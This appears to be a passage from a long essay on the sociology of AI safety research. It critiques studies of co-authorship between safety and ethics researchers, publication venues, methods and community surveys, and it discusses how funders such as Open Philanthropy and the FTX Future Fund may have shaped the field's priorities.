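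Members of the community could answer much of this from work they had already published. Two years before the search, Beckstead wrote that his probabilities were betting odds, at which he would be about equally willing to bet for or against, and that they did not come from detailed models confirmed by strong evidence. On this view, someone who gives a number claims no more confidence than someone who says "plausible", and the number is easier to challenge. But people can repeat the number without the explanation, just as they can repeat a forum post's claim without its epistemic status.

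Beckstead's forecast also took material limits into account, including how far hardware could improve and whether progress might stagnate. So the neglect that Bareis and colleagues found in journals doesn't extend to all of the community's forecasting. Beckstead did, however, treat computing power mainly as a quantity rather than something companies and governments compete to control. The case for worry also doesn't require machines to be conscious. One of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed lists planning, persuasion and hacking among the abilities that would make a system dangerous, and a machine could have all of these without consciousness.

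Their sample excludes forum posts and blogs, and includes authors with no evident tie to the community. They also refer to "many" and "some" papers without giving counts. They do show that a good deal of peer-reviewed writing leaves its premises undefended, though those premises may still be true.

Their own paper passed peer review with two mistakes that forum readers would probably have corrected within a day. It calls AlphaGo, the program that mastered the game of Go, "Aleph Alpha", which is the name of a German AI company. It also counts the investor Marc Andreessen among the longtermists who spread alarm about AI, though he is well known for dismissing such fears.

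### A code of research norms

In July 2026 Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposed a code intended to make safety research easier to check. He argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that ordinary AI research tries to show what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what it won't do, even under attack. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may still fail disastrously in the rest. The code has eight principles, which ask researchers to:

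1. Register their plans in advance and release code, data and models, unless doing so would be dangerous.
2. Report failed experiments, funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Make claims no stronger than the evidence.
4. Get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim.
5. Keep data and models available in stable, documented versions.
6. Publish criticism alongside the original paper.
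7. Maintain a list of known uncertainties and update it.
8. Separate conjecture from fact.

The eighth principle changes in the scoring guide, where it becomes a requirement to tell decision-makers what a result does and doesn't imply. This is also useful, but it is a different duty.

The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work needs only clear labels, a short list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts, while a claim used to justify releasing a system has to meet nearly every requirement. Researchers may withhold dangerous material or share it only with vetted outsiders, but a named committee has to record the reason and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. To discourage superficial compliance, a lottery would decide which important claims an outside team must test. Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for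 such tests.

The evidence for the fourth principle comes from a small pilot in which Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%, and he did all the coding himself. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, so the researchers were more willing to admit uncertainty than to have someone else test their results.

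In a second exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers against the code, from 0 to 2 on each principle. For independent verification, his table shows an average of 0.75 for papers on training models from human preferences, 1 for those on interpretability and robustness, and zero only for those on red-teaming and safety evaluation. He writes that this principle scored near zero in every group, which contradicts the table. He does not claim to have shown that following the code improves research, and he proposes a trial to test whether it does.

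The code would help most with experiments on existing models, which another team can repeat, and less with forecasts of extinction. Where data are scarce, Navaie recommends giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In the 2022 tournament, however, accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same views about long-term risk, so weighting them by accuracy would have barely changed the estimate.

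A claim's use can also change, which creates a difficulty. Someone who speculates on a forum that models might deceive their trainers is doing exploratory work and has to do little more than label it as such. If a congressional fellow later cites the post to support a bill, the same claim belongs in the strictest category. Somebody would have to notice the change, but the post's author may never hear about the bill.

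## How insular is AI safety research?

Outsiders can independently test a safety claim only if they know about it and care enough to check it. A field is insular to the extent that its members work with, read, hire and check one another instead of people outside the field. It may be insular in some of these ways and open in others. For example, the physicists Knorr Cetina studied wrote papers with colleagues on the same experiment, but physicists anywhere could challenge the results.

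Researchers have examined four aspects of insularity in AI safety: who writes papers together, where the papers appear, what methods they use, and how much people in the field disagree. The evidence on the first three comes from counts of published papers, so it describes AI safety research, while the evidence on disagreement comes mostly from the AI safety community.

### Who writes papers with whom

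*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) looks for a divide between AI safety and AI ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Because the keywords caught many unrelated papers, they then used a language model to check whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

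They labelled each paper by its keywords. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. They labelled each author by the combined keywords from all of that author's papers. Then they removed authors with only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

Excluding authors with only one paper left 4,564 authors. Of these, 51% had used both kinds of keyword, compared with 9% of those excluded. Some of this difference arises because authors with more papers have more chances to use both kinds of keyword. But it also suggests that people who keep publishing in these fields often touch on both.

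In Roytburg and Miller's network, a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of ties were within safety or within ethics. Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because each tie between the fields counts against both groups but appears only once in the total. Suppose there are 100 ties, of which 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. Then 83% of all ties are within a field. Safety researchers take part in 64 ties, of which 47 (73%) are within their field, and ethics researchers take part in 53, of which 36 (68%) are within theirs.

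### Is 83% a lot?

People who chose their co-authors at random would often end up with someone from their own field. If a share *p* of authors belongs to one group, the chance that both ends of a random tie fall in that group is *p*², and the chance that both fall in the other group is (1 − *p*)². So the expected share of ties within a group is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The network has 1,233 authors who used only safety keywords and 1,003 who used only ethics keywords, so the safety group makes up about 55% of the two combined. With that split, random mixing would put 50.5% of ties within groups, and the observed 83.1% is about 66% of the way from there to complete separation. If one group had made up a third of the authors, random mixing would give 56%, and 83.1% would be about 62% of the way. If it had made up only a tenth, random mixing would give 82%, and 83.1% would be barely above chance.

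The labels cause a more serious problem, because they come from the same papers as the ties. Suppose one person has written only about safety and another only about ethics. They can't have written a paper together in this collection, since it would count in both their records and at least one of them would no longer be a pure case. If the calculation had used only such people, every tie would be within a group and the answer would be 100%. The crossing ties must therefore involve authors with mixed records. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned these authors to whichever side they leaned towards, although they describe the ties as joining people "exclusively focused" on one field. (The 47, 36 and 17 in the example imply a *p* of about 0.55 as well, so the baseline hardly changes.)

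This overlap also inflates the result. Anyone with two papers in the collection shares at least half of their record with any co-author, so the two tend to get the same label whatever else they work on. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random 1,000 times, but this doesn't remove the problem, because shuffling breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers. A fairer count would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

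Their second network largely avoids this difficulty. It links papers that share an author, and each paper's label depends only on its own words. Of these links, 71.2% were within a field. Random mixing would give about 50%, so the literature is roughly 42% of the way to complete separation. The fields are still divided, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

Neither number shows whether AI safety and AI ethics are unusually far apart, because Roytburg and Miller compare their network only with randomly scrambled versions of it. No real pair of specialties mixes at random. A paper on machine translation requires knowledge of translation, so most of its authors will have written about the subject before. If the same procedure also gave 83% for machine translation and speech recognition, the figure would reflect specialisation in general, whereas a result of 65% would make AI safety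 and AI ethics look unusually separate.

### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ben lies on a chain between Ana and Chloe. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains, and the best-connected 1% lie on 58%. (The abstract attributes the 88.1% to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.)

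This result is weak evidence that contact between the fields depends on a handful of go-betweens, because well-connected people lie on most chains in any network with some very well-connected members. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains between the two made-up groups. Only the remaining 1.7 percentage points of the original figure reflect the division between safety and ethics.

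They then deleted the best-connected authors. With 100 gone, the share of chains that passed through the top 1% fell to zero, which they take as evidence of extreme fragility. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so all of them were among the 100, and the share fell to zero in the shuffled network too. A more informative result is that removing 400 authors raised the share of ties within a field from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that prolific authors work across the divide more than others do.

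Their figures on distance also suggest that the two fields are not closed to each other. A chain of at most five steps links 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so two ethics researchers are slightly harder to connect than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If field labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of cross-field pairs would be linked, so there is some separation, but at seven steps the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

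### Where the papers appear

All these results depend on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva with Serena Oduro, defines it more narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. Work on making an ordinary image classifier more reliable goes into a separate category. Silva re-sorted papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, but only 27% of the safety papers met the narrower definition. Most of the others were about reliability or machine learning in general. Many of the authors counted as safety researchers in the co-authorship network were therefore probably engineers who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. How seldom they write with ethicists is weak evidence about people who do see themselves as safety researchers.

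Silva's study covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used language models to classify the papers by title and abstract, identifying 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it exceeded the number of ethics papers for the first time. Most of the people who wrote these safety papers must be fairly recent arrivals, which is some evidence that the field is not closed.

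General conferences on machine learning or language processing published 97.1% of the safety papers. The other 63 (2.9%) appeared at three conferences on ethics and society. Those three published 2.5% of all papers in the collection, so safety papers appeared there only slightly more often than chance would predict, even though the subjects overlap. About a third of ethics papers appeared at the ethics conferences, and the rest at the general ones.

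These figures can support arguments both for and against insularity. Safety researchers rarely submit work to the people most likely to question their priorities, but they do submit it to referees from across machine learning, most of whom have no stake in AI safety. They have little choice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that there is still no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone. AI ethics has its own conferences, so by this measure it is the more self-contained field.

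The comparison leaves out the venues where AI safety is most likely to be insular. Silva excludes workshops, journals and preprints, and Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints because they are not peer-reviewed. Neither study counts forum posts, so researchers who publish only on the Alignment Forum are missing from both sets of figures. Those who also publish at machine-learning conferences are counted only for their conference papers, which are written for outsiders.

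### What the papers study, and how

Three subfields account for 72% of the safety papers in Silva's collection. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, makes up 35%. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, makes up 19%, and training models to behave as intended makes up 18%. This is a narrow range, but ethics research is also concentrated. Its three largest subfields (privacy, fairness in who gets what, and biased portrayals of social groups) account for 60% by Silva's count. These shares depend on how finely Silva divided each field. Splitting interpretability into four topics, for example, would make safety research look more varied.

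More surprisingly, only 28 papers (1.3%) were mainly about keeping control of an AI system that resists it, detecting deception and scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. These are some of the AI safety community's main concerns. Its members may write little about them, but more likely they publish that work outside these conferences, since much of it circulates as preprints, company reports and forum posts.

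The two fields use quite different evidence. A paper can appear in more than one row of this table.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Examine a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Design attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About one in ten ethics papers studies people, roughly ten times the rate among safety papers. Silva also reports that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. That contrast is less striking than it looks, because a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count under the coding rules. An abstract that warned of human extinction but no other harm would have been coded as not mentioning harm to people.

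### Race and the boundary of safety

Silva collected these figures to support an argument about racism. The cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all humanity. Silva applies this to AI safety and argues that the field's definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. Before presenting the results, Silva describes what would contradict this view, such as research on racial harm growing at the general conferences alongside safety research.

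Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, but none focuses on it or names Black communities. Across safety and ethics, 254 papers focus on race, and more than half of them appeared at the three small ethics conferences. Silva's rules usually classify work on social bias in language models as ethics, which made part of this division inevitable, so the study also recorded each abstract's vocabulary regardless of its category. Only three of the 254 described racial harm in the language of safety.

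Some of those papers concern problems caused by safety work. Several found that software for removing toxic language treats speakers of African American English unfairly, and one found that training meant to align a model can harm racialised users. The papers still presented these findings as ethics research. This is the study's strongest evidence of insularity, because it means people who build a safety measure may never come across a paper about the damage it does.

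The counts are weaker evidence for Silva's explanation. The paper concludes that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. But most safety abstracts don't mention any social group, so Black communities may be missing because the abstracts rarely mention people in general. The figures would also look much the same if researchers had simply divided the work between two fields. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to find out whether colleagues, referees and funders treat a safety researcher's proposal to study racial harm as safety work or advise the researcher to take it elsewhere.

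### Why so few researchers study people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked researchers about one of these gaps, surveying 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewing 17. The survey included 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 who work on governance, and 10 who work on moral and philosophical questions.

The technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines significantly less than the social and governance researchers did. They also knew less about qualitative methods than the social researchers did and saw less advantage in research on people. One suspected that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. But researchers in every discipline thought studies of people would be more useful than their current practice suggested, and some of the sharpest criticism of standard tests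 came from technical researchers, one of whom complained that colleagues settle on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 and then declare it the measure of goodness.

Lack of time and money seems to deter researchers from interviews and experiments more than prejudice does. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). A preference not to do such research scored 1.3. One interviewee had designed a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. At these prices, even a researcher who respects interviews and experiments might run a benchmark instead.

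Status also matters, though the survey doesn't capture it well. A woman in a highly theoretical group avoided studies of people because she feared her colleagues would dismiss such work as "woman" research. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks planned to slip social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which brings the two fields together. People who attend it are probably more interested in other disciplines than most safety researchers are, and those who volunteered for interviews were probably even more so. The true gap between technical researchers and everyone else may therefore be wider than the survey suggests. Bo and colleagues also warn against what they call "human-washing", adding a few human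 participants to make a study look more valid than it is.

### How broad is the research?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), two critics of the divide, found a much more varied field in an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two academic databases for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, followed references from 11 influential papers, and read 383 papers in all. The most common subject was noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled training examples. The least common of their eight types of risk was undesirable behaviour by an AI system, a category that includes the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the traditions of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and that people should not have to believe in existential risk to belong to the field.

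This is good evidence against describing all AI safety research as the work of one movement. But the result depends partly on the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so it will bring in many papers whose authors only wanted a more accurate classifier. The search also ended in November 2023, and the review leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as its authors acknowledge. A varied field could also still be insular, with 20 topics studied by 20 groups that never read one another's work.

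The review doesn't really contradict Silva's finding that three subfields dominate. It counts much of the work that Silva put in other categories as safety research, and most of Silva's safety papers came out after the period it covers. Whether AI safety is narrow therefore depends mostly on how it is defined.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 paper comes closer to studying the community. It covers 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences. Its safety sample combines the 383 papers from the earlier review with 1,397 more from 35 organisations and various individual researchers. The organisations include some that are central to the community, such as MIRI and Redwood Research, and large companies such as Google and Meta. The paper still excludes blog posts.

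One of the two researchers read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. For example, only ethics researchers paid much attention to people who can't appeal against an automated decision or to software that manages workers, and only safety researchers paid much attention to AI systems that secretly cooperate with one another or tamper with the signals used to train them.

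AI safety and AI ethics researchers both worked on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, but often with different goals. An ethics researcher may study how to explain a model's decisions in order to help someone whom a bank has refused a loan, while a safety researcher may do so to find out whether the model is hiding something.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to measure how similar safety and ethics papers are in meaning. The two fields have grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Safety researchers may be taking up questions that ethics researchers asked first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mention the possibility that so many scientists now write with the help of AI that all papers are starting to sound the same.

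### The argument between the fields

People in AI safety and AI ethics have reasons for keeping their distance from each other, and Roytburg and Miller describe two common ones. Critics of AI safety say that people already harmed by AI are being asked to wait until speculative dangers have passed. Critics of AI ethics say that engineers can't tell from words such as "justice" and "inclusivity" what to change in a model.

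Prominent advocates of AI safety have made the first complaint easy to believe. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. According to Silva, he replied that once humanity is extinct, all the other issues will no longer matter. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that he considered machines smarter than people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Someone can hold this view and still think that bias deserves plenty of work, but hearing it is unlikely to make a researcher who has spent ten years on discrimination want to collaborate.

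Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four responses to the tension. Some people try to discredit the other side. Some avoid the subject and say they just want to get on with the technical work. Others share conferences and committees politely but never discuss their disagreements. The last group looks for problems that both fields need to solve and argues openly about the rest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this last approach. They think shared problems are the best place to start, and say that finding out how to connect the communities themselves would take anthropological or sociological research.

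IASEAI is an attempt to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, and the early reports are mixed. One of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed said the 2026 conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the attempts to bridge the two fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller, who presented their paper there, noted that the conference's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. But an interviewee said the two sides had the same goals and differed mainly in their methods, and a philosopher said the hard part was finding someone to work with. If that difficulty is typical, introducing researchers to each other might help more than further debate about priorities.

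### How much do members disagree?

Members of a group can disagree with each other even if they rarely work with outsiders. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about how advanced AI would arrive and what it would do. Seven expected the first human-level system to be much like today's large language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions. These counts are minimums, because not every interview covered every subject.

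When the interviewer asked the experts what mistakes the community had made, the most common answers included being too insular, relying too heavily on theoretical arguments, and not thinking independently enough. Some cited supporting the leading AI companies and some cited calling for a pause in AI development, but the experts did not generally agree on any one mistake.

The interviewer deliberately looked for experts with different opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement. But everyone approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI or with similar views took part, which would understate it. The interviews therefore show that people who already take the risk seriously disagree widely about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

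AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports on surveys of about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. AE Studio, which works on less popular approaches to alignment, recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. It asked people what they believed and then what they thought their community believed.

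Respondents' own views often differed from what they predicted others would say. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They generally rejected the idea that alignment research is incompatible with making AI more capable, but thought that others accepted it. Effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, yet predicted that the movement would put AI risk first. Only about a quarter agreed that the movement's shift towards longtermism had been good, while their predictions implied that more than 40% would.

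AE Studio thinks effective altruists may have mistaken the priorities of major funders for those of ordinary members. That would fit Taillandier's interview with the Open Philanthropy researcher who thought the leadership had moved away from the rest of the movement. If people regularly overestimate how much everyone else agrees, they may keep their doubts to themselves, as several people in the Berkeley stories did. The community would then seem more uniform than it is, to outsiders and to its own members.

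Another possible explanation is that the predictions were accurate about the community as a whole and wrong only about the volunteers who answered the survey. The alignment researchers were very good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found most promising, so they were not simply out of touch. They largely agreed on this subject, favoring interpretability and tests of what models can do, with much less enthusiasm for theoretical work. But they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or covered enough of the possible approaches. AE Studio, which works on neglected approaches, takes this as support for funding them.

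The survey respondents were also similar in other ways. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers, compared with two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative. These similarities can affect opinions about the work. According to AE Studio, men and women gave meaningfully different answers about whether alignment research requires a background in engineering, so researchers in a field with more women might have a different idea of who is qualified to join.

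## Do the studies show that the network set AI safety's priorities?

To say that the AI safety community set the field's priorities is to make a causal claim, and often several. A dominant funder, a common vocabulary and like-minded members are not enough to prove it, because a field with all three could still study what it would have studied anyway. The table separates four of these causal claims, and its last column gives the counterfactual for each, meaning what would have happened without the supposed cause.

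| Claim | Evidence | Other explanations | Missing counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants enlarged the field | Growth in money, staff and papers | ChatGPT drew people in; recipients had already decided to join | The size of the field without the grants |
| Grants changed what researchers studied | Calls for proposals; a turn towards experiments after 2015 | Better models made experiments possible; researchers advised the funders | The same researchers' topics without the money |
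| Personal ties, not arguments, moved the funders | Friendships, shared houses, hiring | Persuasive arguments; progress in AI; scientists who worried independently | The same funder's decision with different friends |
| The community changed government agendas | Fellows, advisers, similar wording | ChatGPT; warnings from eminent scientists; rivalry between states | What officials would have done without the advice |

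Nobody has yet filled in the last column, but the evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

### Did grants enlarge the field?

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, meant to shape the field's priorities. It grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities, and was led by GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why AI would be a major priority and wrote that he wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks, even if the first projects proved useless. He planned fellowships and academic centres, and his staff were looking for past cases in which philanthropists had helped a technical field to grow. His colleague Daniel Dewey was more tentative. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, Dewey said growth might not be the right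 strategy but was at least something to "measure and track".

By one member's count, the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. But if ChatGPT would have drawn in 400 of those 700 extra workers without grants, grants account for at most 300. Open Philanthropy's technical grants also seem to have fallen between 2022 and 2024 while the field was expanding, which weakens the case that grants drove the growth, though papers can appear years after the grant that paid for them.

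Some interest in AI safety research existed before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on keeping AI beneficial, using $10 million from Elon Musk. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of its own investigation that year, reports that the institute received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000 to fund more of the projects. Some applicants presumably cared about the risks before funding was offered. Others may have reworded existing proposals, in which case the money could have produced more "safety" papers without changing anyone's work.

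In *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007), the sociologist Tim Bartley studied how foundations build a field through the case of forest certification, in which independent inspectors vouch that timber comes from well-managed forests. He used interviews, documents and grant records to reconstruct how foundations coordinated their giving, supported new organisations and drew environmental groups into the scheme. This is stronger evidence than a grant total because it shows what the foundations did at each stage and who responded.

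A similar history of AI safety could start from Karnofsky's 2016 plan and check which organisations existed before their first grant, who proposed them, and who else was willing to fund them. It would probably show that some research groups owe their existence to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's effect on the field as a whole would be harder to establish, because AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable and would have employed some safety researchers even if no foundation had taken an interest.

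### Did grants change what researchers studied?

Alignment research became more practical around the time Open Philanthropy became active. *What just happened?*, a history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a partial shift towards experiments on machine-learning systems. A funder who paid for experiments could have caused this shift, but the author gives most attention to essays by the researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that people might build AGI from existing methods without any new insight into intelligence. If he was right, researchers could usefully study existing systems.

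Researchers may also have influenced the funder. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's two scientific advisers on AI were Dario Amodei, then at Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. They suggested research on teaching algorithms human values, making their decisions easier to understand, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar settings. The next year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Amodei as lead author, set out an overlapping agenda. Someone who saw only the foundation's later grants and the papers that followed might conclude that the foundation had chosen the agenda, when much of the agenda came from its advisers.

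Some grant recipients were already convinced that AI safety was a problem before they were funded. Stuart Russell publicly agreed that there was a value alignment problem soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Open Philanthropy's first grant to his Berkeley centre came in August 2016, so it can't have caused his concern, though it may have changed what his students worked on.

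In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how grants redirect scientists in another field. He studied the US National Institutes of Health, which let scientists propose their own subjects but also requested applications on subjects it had chosen. Myers compared the wording of these requests with that of scientists' earlier publications to estimate how far each person would have to move from their usual work, then examined how much money it took to attract scientists from further away. Even a small change of direction was expensive, but the scientists who pursued these targeted grants tended to be more productive, which might more than offset the extra cost.

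If AI researchers are as reluctant to change subject, most safety grants will go to people who were already close to the subject, and a small programme won't redirect a discipline. But changing subject may be easier in AI. A biologist may need new equipment and years of practice with a different organism, while someone who already works on language models can start testing them for deception on the same computers.

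Researchers could apply Myers's measure of distance to a call for AI safety proposals. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between successful applicants' papers and the call rises from 0.3 before the award to 0.6 afterwards. If the figure for unsuccessful applicants rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over the same period, and the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the grants account for at most about 0.1 of the 0.3 rise. The rest would have happened anyway, perhaps because the subject had become fashionable.

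### What could the collapse of FTX show?

Subtracting one group's change from another's is called **difference-in-differences**. It works best when something outside the researchers' control suddenly affects one group, as the bankruptcy of FTX did in November 2022. Suppose the Future Fund's grantees published 10 papers a year before the collapse and 9 a year after it, while similar groups without the fund's money went from 10 to 14. With these invented figures, the estimated effect is:

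(9 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −5

Each group of grantees published five fewer papers a year than it would have if it had kept the money. The loss would look like only one paper a year if we compared the grantees' own output before and after, because the other four papers are growth that they missed and everyone else had.

The groups can start at different levels. If the comparison groups had gone from 20 papers to 24, the estimate would still be −5. But the method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both sets of groups would have changed their output by the same amount without the collapse. If a boom raises everyone's output by 40%, groups with 20 papers gain eight and groups with 10 gain four, so the assumption fails.

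OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. If the resulting excitement had raised both groups' output equally, the subtraction would remove its effect. But suppose the grantees already studied language models, and the excitement raised their output by three more papers a year than it raised the comparison groups'. It would then have hidden part of the damage, and the true effect of the collapse would be −8. If the comparison groups had gained three more than the grantees, the true effect would be only −2.

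Other funders also offered support, including Open Philanthropy, which invited applications from people who had lost FTX money. Suppose half the grantees replaced all their funding and lost no output. An average effect of −5 would then mean that the other half lost an average of 10 papers each. The calculation would measure only the loss that remained after other funders had helped, so it would understate the original grants' effect on output.

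The fund also did not choose its grantees at random. It may have picked people who were about to publish much more than their peers, or newcomers who needed several years to publish anything. Researchers usually check the parallel-trends assumption by comparing trends in the years before funding began, but a group that the fund helped to start would have no earlier years.

Another problem is that the fund closed so soon that much of the research it paid for would have appeared afterward. The bankruptcy stopped the payments, and recipients also had to return some of the money. Even a reliable estimate of lost papers would mainly show an effect on the size of the field. Finding out whether the fund changed priorities would also require comparing the share of each group's papers that dealt with subjects such as loss of control over AI.

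### How did a sceptical funder change his mind?

Finding out whether friends or arguments persuaded a funder requires a different method, because the question is about particular people. Karnofsky is the best-documented case. His views mattered because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to its leaders' judgement. He went from sceptic to advocate, and in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) he called this change a major factor in the foundation's decision to work on AI risk.

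**Process tracing** tests explanations of a single case. An investigator works out what steps each explanation requires and what traces those steps should have left, then looks for the traces. A document supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely to exist under the first. Let A be the explanation that arguments moved the funder, T the explanation that ties did, and E a document. Then:

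odds of A against T after seeing E = odds before × P(E given A) ÷ P(E given T)

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. The funder later writes an account that credits arguments. Perhaps 90% of people moved by arguments would write this, but so would 80% of people moved by friends, since few people think they changed their minds to fit in. The account raises the probability of A only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose instead that an investigator finds an old email in which the funder admits that he can't follow the argument but trusts the people making it. If the chance of such an email is 2% under A and 20% under T, the probability of A falls to 9%. (All these percentages are invented.)

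| Document | Points to | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A private message deferring to friends | Ties | None |
| Easier terms for friends' organisations than for strangers' | Ties | Mixed evidence |
| Objections written before the change, with reasons for dropping them | Arguments | His 2012 criticism and a partial explanation in 2016 |
| Notes of a search for critics before the decision | Arguments | Notes of conversations with three computer scientists in 2014 |
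| Meetings with MIRI, jobs for people from the community, a later account that credits arguments | Both | All of these |

The order of events also matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Karnofsky first hears about AI risk, from people later associated with effective altruism |
| June 2010 | He writes about AI risk on GiveWell's blog |
| May 2012 | He publishes his criticism of MIRI |
| 2013 | He moves to San Francisco |
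| January 2014 | Open Philanthropy's investigation begins |
| June 2014 | He guesses that people are neglecting AI risk without good reason |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out |
| Early 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference in Puerto Rico |
| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy names AI risk as a priority |
| August 2015 | It publishes its investigation |
| May 2016 | It announces that AI will be a major priority that year |
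| September 2016 | Karnofsky explains how his views changed |

Karnofsky took the subject seriously early on. In his post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't think donating to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was a good use of money. In 2011 he argued about AI with Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main donors.

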